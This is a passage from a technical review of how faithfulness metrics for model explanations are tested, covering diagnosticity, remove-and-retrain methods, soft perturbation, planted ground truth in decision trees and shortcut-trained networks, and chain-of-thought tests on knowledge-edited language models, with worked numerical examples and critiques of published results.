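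Faithfulness correlation did no better than a dummy metric that ignores the explanation. After minor disturbances, about a third of the attribution methods kept their rank, which is what random rankings of three methods would give. After disruptive disturbances, its scores got worse in 47% of cases when the noise was in the image and 55% when it was in the weights, close to the 50% expected by chance. The dummy metric, which Hedström and colleagues built to check their toolkit, always returns the same scores. It therefore got 1 for staying steady under minor disturbances and 0 for reacting to disruptive ones, an average of 0.5.

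A high combined score is harder to interpret. When two sets of scores differ only by chance, p-values average 0.5, so a good metric with a little random noise should average little more than that for steadiness within a method. Most of the ten metrics did score about 0.5 there, and the dummy scored 1. The disruptive half also depends on the doubtful assumption that a valid metric's scores should fall when noise scrambles the network's weights. The attribution method might explain the scrambled network quite faithfully, and then the scores shouldn't necessarily fall. Hedström and colleagues accept that the expected fall may not always occur, and they don't expect any metric to get a perfect score on that part.

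### Diagnosticity

A more direct approach is to put a better explanation beside a worse one and see which gets the higher score. Chan, Kong and Liang did this for attributions of text classifiers in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*. They define the diagnosticity of a metric F as

D(F) = P(F scores u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

Estimating diagnosticity requires pairs of explanations, u and v, in which u is very likely the more faithful. In v, every word gets a random importance between 0 and 1, which can't reflect the model because it is generated without using the model. u comes from an attribution method picked at random from a set that includes LIME, word omission, saliency maps and integrated gradients. Diagnosticity is then the share of pairs in which the metric gives u the better score.

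Here is the calculation for five invented pairs and two metrics. One metric is comprehensiveness, and the other is 1 if deleting the top word flips the predicted label and 0 otherwise.

| Pair | Comprehensiveness of u | Comprehensiveness of v | Label flip for u | Label flip for v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
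| 5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Comprehensiveness orders four of the five pairs correctly, so its diagnosticity is 0.8. The label-flip metric orders two correctly and ties on the other three. Its diagnosticity is 0.4, because the formula requires u to score strictly higher and a tie therefore counts as a miss. If ties counted as half, as they do in AUROC, it would be 0.7. A low diagnosticity can therefore mean that a metric orders pairs wrongly or only that it often produces ties.

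Chan, Kong and Liang drew 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two models, BERT and a smaller convolutional network (CNN). The averages over datasets were:

| Metric | BERT | CNN | Average model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity (adds words, least important first, and correlates importance with probability) | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
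| Correlation (the same idea, but deleting words) | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Fraction of words deleted before the label flips | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether deleting the top word flips the label | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

They recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The main argument for these two is that they take less computation, since monotonicity scores nearly as well and came first for both models on short film reviews. The label-flip metric probably scored 8% mostly because of ties, since deleting one word seldom changes a prediction.

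The 76.7% is also hard to interpret. Chan, Kong and Liang prove that if u is the better explanation with probability above 1 − ε, the diagnosticity estimate is off by less than ε. They assume ε is small but don't measure it. If the real attributions were no better than random in a fifth of cases, even a perfect metric might score only 80%, and most of the apparent errors of comprehensiveness would come from the attributions.

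### Explanations written without the evidence

An experimenter can make a written explanation worse by withholding information from the model that writes it. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022) does this with explanations for a classifier that decides whether a sentence follows from a picture, contradicts it, or does neither. A second model normally writes the explanation from the picture, the sentence and the classifier's label, but in the test it received only one of the three.

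They compared three faithfulness metrics:

- Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) measures how much the explanation helps another model to predict the classifier's label, with a correction for explanations that give the label away.
- Label rationale association (LRA) checks whether the label and the explanation are similarly robust to noise in the input.
- Faithfulness-through-counterfactuals (FTC), their own proposal, rewrites the sentence according to the explanation and checks whether the classifier's answer follows. If the explanation is "the dog is an animal", then "the dog is barking at the girl" becomes "the animal is barking at the girl", which should still follow from the picture.

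| What the explanation writer receives | LAS | LRA | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.047 | 0.788 | 0.126 |
| Sentence only | −0.035 | 0.561 | −0.200 |
| Picture only | −0.063 | 0.298 | −0.055 |
| Label only | 0.068 | 0.630 | −0.245 |

LAS fails because it gives its highest score to explanations written from the label alone. This is probably because an explanation's wording reveals the label (a sentence of the form "A is not B" nearly always goes with a contradiction), and the correction doesn't fully remove this advantage. If Sia and colleagues had withheld the label in every version, LAS would have passed, so the result depends a good deal on what is withheld.

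A pass is less informative than a failure, because the writer is a separate model that never sees inside the classifier, even when it gets all three inputs. Withholding the picture gives the writer less information about the example, but doesn't necessarily make its explanation less faithful to the classifier. Sia and colleagues claim only that explanations written from all three inputs are less pathological, not that they are faithful.

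### A low bar

People usually choose between two or three explanations that all look reasonable, and a metric that can tell such explanations from random ones may not help them choose. For example, a metric could simply reward attributions for giving low importance to words such as "the" and "of". It would usually score a reasonable-looking attribution above a random one without using the model, but it could not distinguish two attributions that both highlight adjectives. Tomsett and colleagues' edge detection exposes a similar gap for images.

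Chan, Kong and Liang used two metrics to rank four attributions of the CNN's prediction for the review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Sufficiency ranked word omission first and LIME last, while the fraction of words deleted before the label flips ranked LIME first and word omission last. The two metrics have diagnosticities of 72% and 64% on this dataset and model, so both usually rank a real attribution above a random one, yet they ranked the real ones here in opposite orders.

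A harder test would use two plausible explanations, only one of which is true of the model. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) attempts this for written explanations by extending diagnosticity to models with edited knowledge.

### Surprise or reliance

Most of these metrics delete or replace part of the input, so the model's confidence may fall because the altered input is out-of-distribution rather than because the model relied on what was removed.

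In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. Their network classified 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way got 63.53% right. Most of the information needed for the task was evidently still there, so about 63 of the 76 points the original network lost came from its unfamiliarity with such images.

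This matters when comparing explanations because it may not affect them all equally. If one attribution picks out a compact patch and another picks out scattered dots, masking one may produce an image less like the training data than masking the other. Unfamiliar inputs also allow manipulation, since a developer can train a model to behave differently on masked inputs.

### Retraining after removal

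Hooker and colleagues address this with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They compute an attribution for every training and test image, replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the modified images. The more its accuracy falls, the better the attribution method. The modified test images are no longer unlike the network's training data, because the training images were modified in the same way.

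One test of retraining the model after removing features used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. The features were ranked in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones on top. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly as the useless features were removed, so the worst ranking looked informative. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features, 75% of the total, were gone.

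On three sets of real photographs, gradient heatmaps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than a random choice of pixels. Only certain methods that combine many noisy estimates, such as VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, were clearly better. If ROAR is right, these results cast doubt on the assumption behind diagnosticity that real attributions are more faithful than random ones. Chan, Kong and Liang worked with text, so their results don't necessarily conflict with these, but we can't simply assume that ε is small.

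A serious weakness of ROAR, though, is that it tests a different network from the one the attribution explains. Suppose the original network recognises boats by the water around them, and a faithful attribution marks the water. When the water is removed, a new network can learn to recognise hulls instead, so its accuracy holds up and the faithful attribution scores poorly. ROAR can also give a good score to an unfaithful attribution if it marks pixels that are informative about the class but that the original network ignored.

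Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the original and that redundant features can make a good attribution score poorly. They argue that when accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network, and that removing different fractions of the pixels should reveal a sharp drop once a whole redundant set is gone. This is reasonable for features the original network had to use, but ROAR seems better suited to finding where a dataset holds information about the class than to finding what a particular network used.

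ROAR also takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each attribution method and each level of removal. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) applied ROAR to eight methods at five levels, with three runs each, for a total of 120 rounds of training. This was too much to do on ImageNet, so the evaluation used the much smaller images of CIFAR-10.

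### What the holes give away

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) identified a new confound that retraining introduces in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole where the object was. The retrained network can infer the answer from the hole's position, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the good attribution gets a bad score.

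They express this with mutual information, I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. With C for the class, M for the mask of removed pixels and x′ for the image after the holes have been filled:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is what the test should measure, the information about the class in the remaining pixels once the mask is known. The second is the information about the class in the mask itself. The last term can cancel the second, but it is zero when the holes are plainly visible, as flat grey areas are, and then everything the mask reveals about the class counts toward the score.

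Their solution, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the holes hard to see by filling them with values estimated from neighbouring pixels, plus some noise. In their experiments, this made the rankings of attribution methods more consistent between removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first. They also found that skipping the retraining did not significantly change the results. This reduced the computation by up to 99% and let them test the original network again instead of a retrained one.

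Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, ranked eight attribution methods by ordinary pixel removal across several networks and datasets. The Spearman correlation between rankings exceeded 0.8 in only two of 18 comparisons between two networks on the same dataset, and in only five of 18 comparisons between two datasets. When the researchers repeated four of the settings with ROAD, no correlation exceeded 0.8.

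Some of this variation may be real, because the most faithful method for one network needn't be the most faithful for another. That doesn't explain the variation between the two orders of removal, which Duan and colleagues compared on the same network and images. But they tested only two such pairs with ROAD, and 0.8 is a demanding threshold when there are just eight methods to rank. Their results are reason to doubt that ROAD makes rankings consistent in general, but not that it reduces the leak. They also object that ROAD doesn't really remove pixels, since it replaces them with values that may influence the network. This is hard to avoid, because a replacement close enough to the original to look natural may also restore some of the information the experimenter wanted to remove.

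### Softer perturbation

Text is harder to repair than an image because a missing word can't be filled in by averaging its neighbours. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) partly mask every word instead of deleting a few completely. The model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. For a word with importance a, their soft version of sufficiency keeps each number with probability a and sets the rest to zero. Soft comprehensiveness keeps each number with probability 1 − a, so the most important words lose the most. This resembles dropout, a common training technique that blanks out random values, so it may be less unfamiliar to the model than missing words.

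Soft comprehensiveness also uses more of the explanation than ordinary comprehensiveness. Suppose two attributions both select "like" and "movie" as the top two words but disagree about which matters more. Ordinary comprehensiveness gives them the same score when those two words are removed, while the soft version can give them different scores.

Across four datasets and five attribution methods, diagnosticity rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. The improvement is consistent, but even 0.529 is about what guessing would give. The ordinary metrics also did far worse here than the roughly 75% that Chan, Kong and Liang found. The choice of datasets probably doesn't fully explain this gap, since two of the four also appear in the earlier study and both studies used BERT. Ties may have contributed too. Zhao and Aletras's formulas treat any rise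 in probability as zero change, so two explanations can easily get the same score, whereas random masking makes exact ties less likely. Some of the gain could therefore come from breaking ties rather than from more natural inputs.

### Equal amounts of information

Soft perturbation creates its own bias, as Huang and Chan (2026) describe in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. They examined a version of the soft metrics for language models that generate text. This version keeps each word intact with a probability equal to its importance, so the expected number of intact words is the sum of the importance values. An attribution method that assigns high values to all words therefore keeps more of the text and tends to score better on sufficiency, whether or not it has picked the right words.

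Random attributions benefit a lot from this, because random values between 0 and 1 average one half. On long film reviews with a Llama model, they kept about 80 words, while most of the real methods kept around 20. They came second of eight on the uncorrected soft sufficiency score, with 0.132. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own attribution method, came first with 0.138 and kept 62 words. No other method scored above 0.089. The same bias may have lowered the diagnosticities that Zhao and Aletras reported, since their unfaithful explanations were also random values.

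The correction makes every method keep the same expected share of the text, π. It raises all m importance values s₁ to sₘ to a power α, chosen so that

(1/m) × Σ sᵢ^α = π

For example, a method that gives two words importance values of 0.8 and 0.6 keeps 1.4 words on average. Squaring the values gives 0.64 and 0.36, which keeps one word on average, the same as a method that gives 0.9 and 0.1. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve. Raising the values to a power preserves the order of the words but changes the proportions between their values, so the metric scores a slightly altered version of the method's explanation.

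After the correction, random attributions had the lowest average sufficiency of nine methods on both Llama and Mistral, as they should. But on average comprehensiveness, they still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. On short film reviews, their comprehensiveness ranked first with one model and second with the other. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, though Huang and Chan say its design suits soft metrics and might suit other metrics less.

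Their correction equalises the amount of text each method keeps, but blanked-out embeddings may still be unlike anything the model normally receives. On the short reviews, real methods did better than random ones only when π was above about one half. Huang and Chan can't say whether the model needs that much context to do the task or whether the attributions rank the wrong words highest.

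## Planted ground truth for feature attributions

When a metric scores a random attribution above a real one, either the metric has failed or the real attribution is bad, and on an ordinary model it's hard to tell which. Planted ground truth avoids this problem. Experimenters start with a model that uses its input features in a known way, derive the correct attribution from that, and check whether the metric scores it best.

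Suppose a model computes *f* = 3*a* + *b* and ignores a third feature, *c*. All three features equal 1, and deleting a feature sets it to 0. Deleting *a* lowers the output by 3, deleting *b* lowers it by 1, and deleting *c* leaves it unchanged, so the correct attribution is (3, 1, 0).

This setup can test an attribution method by running it on the model and comparing the result with (3, 1, 0). It can also test a metric by comparing its scores for (3, 1, 0) and for a wrong attribution such as (1, 3, 0). With one feature deleted at a time, infidelity is 0 for the correct attribution and (4 + 4 + 0)/3 = 2.67 for the wrong one. Lower infidelity is better, so the metric passes. Barr and colleagues ran this kind of test with shuffled explanations of a linear model, and PGI failed it.

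Planted ground truth is more familiar as a way to test attribution methods than as a way to test metrics. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists 50 works that compare explanations with a truth built into synthetic data. *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems for Health* (2025) treats such benchmarks and faithfulness metrics as separate ways to measure fidelity, another name for faithfulness, with metrics for cases where the truth is unknown. Testing a metric means checking it against such a benchmark.

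As with ROAR, though, what is true of the data may not be true of the model. If the label depends on circles that also happen to be brighter than the other shapes, a network may learn to detect brightness, and the benchmark would then mark a faithful attribution wrong. One solution is to take the ground truth from a model simple enough to read, such as a decision tree. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) calls this a White Box Check. Another is to train an ordinary network on data with a planted clue and confirm that the network uses it.

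### Decision trees as the answer key

*A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) used decision trees to test four metrics. A decision tree makes each prediction by checking one feature at a time, and here each feature is an image pixel.

They used two synthetic datasets of 52,000 images each, 128 by 128 pixels in size. In AIXI-Shape, circles, squares and crosses lie on a black background. TXUXIv3 has similar shapes on textured backgrounds. The trees had to predict a number that depends only on how many shapes of each kind there are:

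label = ½ sin(πc/2) + ¼ sin(πs/2) + ⅙ sin(πr/2)

Here c, s and r are the numbers of circles, squares and crosses. For each dataset, they trained a tree on 50,000 images and computed the metrics on the other 2,000. The trees predicted poorly, with an average error of about 0.26 on labels that must lie between −0.92 and 0.92, but as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out, poor predictions don't affect a test of faithfulness.

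To explain a prediction, they followed the image's path through the tree and marked every pixel tested along it. They weighted these pixels by impurity, which measures how mixed the labels are in a group of training images. In the usual version, pixels whose tests reduce impurity more get more weight. They reasoned that because a tree is transparent, this explanation is perfectly faithful, and a correct metric must give it a perfect score.

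| Metric | Expected score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.787 | 0.298 |
| Pixel correlation (the paper's "faithfulness estimate") | 1 | 0.775 | 0.487 |
| Region perturbation (AOPC with blocks of pixels) | 1 | 0.219 | 0.233 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86,300,000 |

According to the paper's abstract, the best metric is 30% away from the expected value, though 0.787 is only 21% below 1. On the textured images, the best score is 51% below 1. Scores also varied a lot between images. Even on the black backgrounds, infidelity ranged from 0 to 481. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that current metrics aren't reliable enough for real use.

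They attribute the worse results on textured images to out-of-distribution inputs, since a blacked-out patch is more unusual on a textured background than on a black one. That may be part of the reason, but region perturbation did not get worse on those images. They also trained a separate tree for each dataset, so the trees and their explanations changed along with the backgrounds.

The conclusion that the metrics were wrong assumes that the weighted path is the correct explanation and that a correct explanation would score 1, or 0 for infidelity. A tree with two splits is enough to test both assumptions.

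### A tree with two splits

Suppose a decision tree first tests whether pixel A is bright. If it is, the tree outputs 1. If not, the tree tests pixel B and outputs 1 if B is bright and 0 if it is dark. The output is therefore 1 whenever at least one pixel is bright.

Suppose the four possible images are equally common in the training data. Their labels are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a variance of 0.1875, which serves as the impurity at the top of the tree. Splitting on A leaves one half with no variance and the other with a variance of 0.25, for an average of 0.125. A's importance is the reduction, 0.0625. Splitting the second half on B removes the remaining 0.125, which is B's importance. Deleting a pixel means painting it black.

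| Image | Importance of A | Importance of B | Fall in output without A | Fall in output without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bright, B bright | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A bright, B dark | 0.0625 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A dark, B bright | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0 | 1 |
| A dark, B dark | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |

In the first image, the path contains only A, but if A is deleted, the tree tests B and still outputs 1. In the third image, B alone guarantees the output, yet A gets half as much importance as B. A gets 0.0625 for every image because impurity describes how a test sorted the training data, not how the pixel affected the output for a particular image.

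If we add a pixel C that the tree never uses and score the third image with pixel correlation, the importance values are (0.0625, 0.125, 0) and the falls in output are (0, 1, 0), so the correlation is 0.87. An attribution of (0, 1, 0) would score 1. The metric has worked properly here, and the score is below 1 because the importance values don't match the pixels' effects. A similar mismatch could explain some or all of the gap between 0.775 and 1 in the experiment.

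The expected score of 1 for region perturbation is wrong, because the maximum score depends on the image. For the third image, deleting the pixels in the best order gives an AOPC of (1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. For the fourth, every order gives 0. On the shape datasets, a tree's prediction is an average of training labels, so it can't go below −0.92. If the tree predicts 0 for an image, the output can't fall by more than 0.92, so no explanation of that image could score 1.

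Infidelity uses importance values to forecast changes in the output, so the values have to be on the right scale. In the third image, deleting B lowers the output by 1, but the forecast from its importance value is a fall of 0.125, which gives a squared error of 0.77. On the textured images, the average infidelity of 86.3 million corresponds to a typical forecast error of about 9,300, even though the tree's output can't change by more than 1.83. Nearly all of this error must come from the scale of the importance values and the perturbations, so the result is very weak evidence against infidelity as a metric, although it does illustrate how hard an unbounded score is to interpret.

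So the experiment shows that these metrics disagree with impurity-weighted paths, and for at least two of the four, much of the apparent error comes from treating those paths as the ground truth. Scoring some wrong explanations of the same images would also have helped, because a metric that gives the correct explanation 0.787 is still useful for choosing between explanations if it scores all the others lower.

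### Does a tree have one true explanation?

Impurity importance is an unreliable way to weight features in a planted ground truth, because it can depend on the order in which a tree tests them. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, describe a tree that predicts a risk of 80 for people with both a fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. The tree tests for fever first. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, fever gets an importance of 400 and cough gets 800, although the two symptoms play identical roles. A tree that tested for cough first would make the same predictions, but the importance values would be swapped.

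Lundberg and colleagues then add 10 to the risk of everyone with a cough. Cough now matters more, and the new tree tests for it first, but its importance score drops from 800 to 625. They prefer SHAP, an attribution method based on Shapley values. For a person with both symptoms, the first tree predicts a risk 60 points above its average of 20, and SHAP gives each symptom 30 points. An equal split was also the most common answer when they asked 34 people to divide the points.

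SHAP would be a more sensible ground truth for this tree than impurity. But using it means adopting its rule for dividing joint effects, and a metric could then score lower because it favors attributions that follow a different rule.

Using the set of pixels on the path without weights doesn't work either, because some of those pixels can be redundant. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that the problem with the two-split tree gets worse with more features. If the output is 1 whenever any of m features is present, every tree that computes it correctly has a path that tests all m features when one would be enough. They also found redundant features on 55% to 75% of paths in published trees that had been optimised to be small.

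Removing the redundant features can leave many equally good explanations. In *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) use a small tree that recognises a type of orchid from four features. For one flower, the path through the tree tests all four, but features 1 and 4 are enough to guarantee the classification, and so are features 2, 3 and 4. They call such a set a sufficient reason if dropping any feature would lose the guarantee. For one image of a handwritten digit, they counted 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons, some of which had little in common.

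Even a completely transparent model can therefore lack a unique correct attribution. This is consistent with Shanklin and colleagues' argument that an attribution doesn't determine how it should be interpreted. Infidelity tests how well importance values predict changes in the model's output when the input is perturbed, while AOPC uses only their ranking, so we have no reason to expect one set of values to be ideal for both.

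Trees can still provide some fairly safe test cases. Audemard and colleagues show how to efficiently compute which features belong to every sufficient reason and which belong to none. In the orchid example, feature 4 is in both reasons. A metric would be hard to defend if it ranked an attribution that points to features in none of the reasons above one that points to features in all of them.

### Shortcuts planted in trained networks

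The other approach keeps the neural network and plants the ground truth in its training data. In 2022, Zhou and colleagues reassigned the labels in a dataset so that the original content predicted them poorly, then altered the inputs to match the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to photographs. High accuracy then shows that the network uses the alteration. If the new labels are assigned by coin flip, a network that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of 50% on new images, so one that gets 95% right must be using it.

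Bastings and colleagues, also in 2022, planted shortcuts in texts, such as a special word that determined the label. To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they tested it on texts in which the shortcut gave the answer. It classified these almost perfectly, whereas a model trained only on the original texts did not.

High accuracy is good evidence that a model uses the shortcut, but it doesn't determine the correct attribution for each input. Suppose one planted word marks positive texts and another marks negative ones. A network could learn only the positive word and classify every text without it as negative. It would be 100% accurate, but the negative word would have no influence on its answers. A benchmark that rewarded attributions for highlighting that word would then penalise the faithful ones. Deleting the negative word and checking whether the answer changes would reveal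 the problem, although, as usual with such checks, the edited text may be out-of-distribution.

Both groups used their shortcuts to grade attribution methods. One could also use the same models to test a metric, by checking whether it gives a higher score to an attribution that marks the shortcut than to one that marks something else.

### Testing metrics against a known order

Some later work does test metrics, by checking whether they rank explainers correctly rather than whether they give a particular score. *F-Fidelity* (2024) compares metrics on sets of explainers whose correct order of faithfulness is known, using images, text and time series. It calculates the Spearman correlation between the correct order and the metric's order in two ways. The "macro" correlation uses each explainer's overall score across all explanation sizes, and the "micro" correlation averages the correlations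 computed at each size.

The two correlations can differ, because a metric might rank explainers wrongly when explanations contain 10% of the input but correctly at most other sizes, and the overall score might not reveal the mistake. The paper's own metric, which is designed to resist the out-of-distribution problem, did better than existing metrics on both correlations. This experiment avoids the main flaw in the tree experiment because it doesn't require a perfect explanation to score 1, but it still depends on the known order being right.

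The planted model must also be able to expose the metric's particular weaknesses. Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas (2022), in *Truthful Meta-Explanations for Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, included linear networks in their experiments to evaluate their own metric, truthfulness. The metric slightly raises and lowers each feature and counts the importance values whose signs correctly predict whether the output rises or falls. The right signs are easy to establish for a linear model. But truthfulness ignores the size of the values, so for f = 3a + b it gives a perfect score to both (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0), although the second ranks a and b in the wrong order. Getting the signs right on a linear model is therefore no evidence that the metric can rank features.

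### Minimal pairs in a language model

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) moved the planted ground truth into sentences given to an existing language model. Like most work on shortcuts, their study tests attribution methods rather than metrics, but it shows how much harder it is to be sure of the ground truth in such a model.

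They used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features for one of its layers. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses these features to predict whether a film review is positive. They then used SHAP to score each feature's importance to the probe's prediction. The known answers came from 100 minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ by one edit. Some edits removed the only sentiment word, and others added a sentiment clause to the end of a neutral sentence.

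They first checked whether the edits had affected GPT-2's predictions, by measuring how much more likely it was to predict "wonderful" than "awful" as the next word. They then checked whether SHAP gave higher importance to features whose activation the edit had changed than to other features chosen at random.

| Edit | Preference moved in the expected direction | AUROC for SHAP | AUROC for the probe's weights alone |
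|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 77% | 0.520 | 0.503 |
| Insertion | 70% | 0.792 | 0.610 |

The first column may include edits that didn't register but moved the preference in the expected direction by chance. If half of the edits that don't register do this, only about 54% of removals and 40% of insertions registered. For the other pairs, the planted truth may not describe anything that affected this preference.

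SHAP performed close to chance on removals and much better on insertions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a removal spreads its effect thinly over many features, and conclude that attribution detects the presence of an influence more reliably than its absence.

Part of this gap has a simpler explanation. For the linear probe, a feature's SHAP value is w × (x − μ), where w is the feature's weight, x its activation in the sentence and μ its average activation. Suppose w is 2 and μ is 0.1. An insertion that raises the activation from 0 to 3 gives the feature a score of 5.8 in the edited sentence, while a removal that lowers it from 3 to 0 gives a score of −0.2. The activation changes by the same amount in both cases, but SHAP values describe the edited sentence, where a removed feature is no longer active, so its low score may be correct.

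This can't be the whole explanation, because global SHAP values had almost the same AUROCs (0.509 and 0.792), even though they are averages over 2,000 sentences and so are the same for every pair. The position of the edits could matter too. The researchers read the features at the last token, which an added clause replaces, whereas a removed word is often earlier in the sentence. It would be fairer to compare removing a word from the middle of a sentence with adding one there.

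The measure of success is also questionable because it counts every feature whose activation changed as one that SHAP should find. SHAP was explaining the probe, which gave non-zero weight to only about 1,400 of the 32,768 features. A faithful attribution should give zero importance to a feature with no weight in the probe, even if its activation changed.

### From toy models to large ones

The tree results don't imply that metrics will do even worse in realistic settings than on the first dataset, although Miró-Nicolau and colleagues expected this. A tree's output jumps when a pixel crosses a threshold and otherwise stays the same, so most single-pixel changes have no effect. A neural network's output usually changes at least slightly, so some metrics might work better on the network.

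It is no safer to generalise from success on a simple model. In a linear model, each feature contributes independently, so redundancy can't cause errors. Linear models also can't do many of the tasks for which people want explanations. When Mollas and colleagues trained networks to detect hurricane damage in satellite images, the linear one had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 57%, against 93% for a deeper one.

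Researchers can plant ground truth in more capable models. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, for example, does this by editing a language model's knowledge. But the model may have other ways to reach the same answer, which makes it harder to know whether the planted reason produced it.

A result from a toy model is most likely to carry over to a larger model if we know why the metric failed and can find the same cause there. When both pixels are bright, the two-split tree has the same redundancy as the review with two damning words. A metric that deletes features one at a time will miss this redundancy in either case, however large the model is. The cause of the 21% shortfall on the shape images hasn't been established, so we can't use that figure to predict the same metric's error on a language model.

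## Planted ground truth for chains of thought

Although random numbers can serve as an unfaithful attribution, random text doesn't work as an unfaithful chain of thought, because it could score low on a metric just for making no sense. Researchers can create a more convincing unfaithful explanation by editing the facts stored in a model. They can also plant a hint in the prompt, which gives them one known influence on the answer, and check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

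### One answer, two reasons

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava edit the knowledge stored in language models. In one example, they edit one copy of a model so that Rihanna is a researcher and another copy so that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer "No" to "Is Rihanna a singer?", but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is therefore faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

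The test is whether a metric scores the researcher explanation higher than the other explanation when each is attached to the first copy's answer. A metric's causal diagnosticity is the fraction of pairs in which it does so, with a tie counted as half, so a metric that always returns the same score gets 0.5.

| Task | Example | How the reasons differ |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Is Rihanna a singer? | She is a researcher in one copy and a lawyer in the other |
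| Analogies | Athens is to Greece like Paris is to which country, Tonga or France? | Paris is the capital of France in one copy and only a city there in the other |
| Object counting | How many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits? | The answer is 2 in both copies, but in one of them a countertop is a fruit and a grape is furniture |
| Multi-hop reasoning | Questions that need several facts in sequence | One of the facts differs between the copies |

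The main experiments use in-context editing, which puts the new facts at the start of the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. The facts stay in the prompt while the metric runs. The explanations are also synthetic, so that each one states the fact on which the two copies differ, which a model's own explanation might not mention.

The two models were Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each cell gives the diagnosticity for Qwen first and Gemma second:

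| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogies | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.83, 0.89 | 0.56, 0.81 | 0.63, 0.84 | 0.68, 0.59 |
| Early answering | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.53, 0.86 | 0.57, 0.72 | 0.47, 0.44 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.53, 0.43 | 0.59, 0.64 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.40 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.44, 0.49 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.54, 0.43 | 0.43, 0.39 | 0.45, 0.53 |

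According to the published abstract of *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, performance varied across tasks and models, and the filler-tokens metric did best overall. It was the only chain-of-thought metric to do significantly better than guessing on multi-hop questions. CC-SHAP, which compares the input words that influence the answer with those that influence the explanation, ranged from 0.32 to 0.94 on analogies, depending on the model.

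### Why filler tokens came first

Filler tokens did well because the metric in effect compares how confident each explanation makes the model of its answer, which makes the result less impressive. The score is the fall in the answer's probability when dots replace the explanation. The dots are nearly identical for both explanations, so their effect cancels out when the two scores are compared. Suppose the first copy gives "No" a probability of 0.95 after the researcher explanation, 0.85 after the lawyer explanation and 0.70 after the dots. The scores are then 0.25 and 0.15, and the metric orders the pair correctly. If the probability after the dots were 0.20, the scores would be 0.75 and 0.65, in the same order.

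With in-context editing, the prompt already states that Rihanna is a researcher, so an explanation that calls her a lawyer contradicts the prompt and presumably lowers the model's confidence a little. That is a sensible way to tell these two explanations apart. But people normally use the filler-token test to find out whether a model needs its chain of thought at all, and for that purpose the effect of the dots is exactly what they want to measure.

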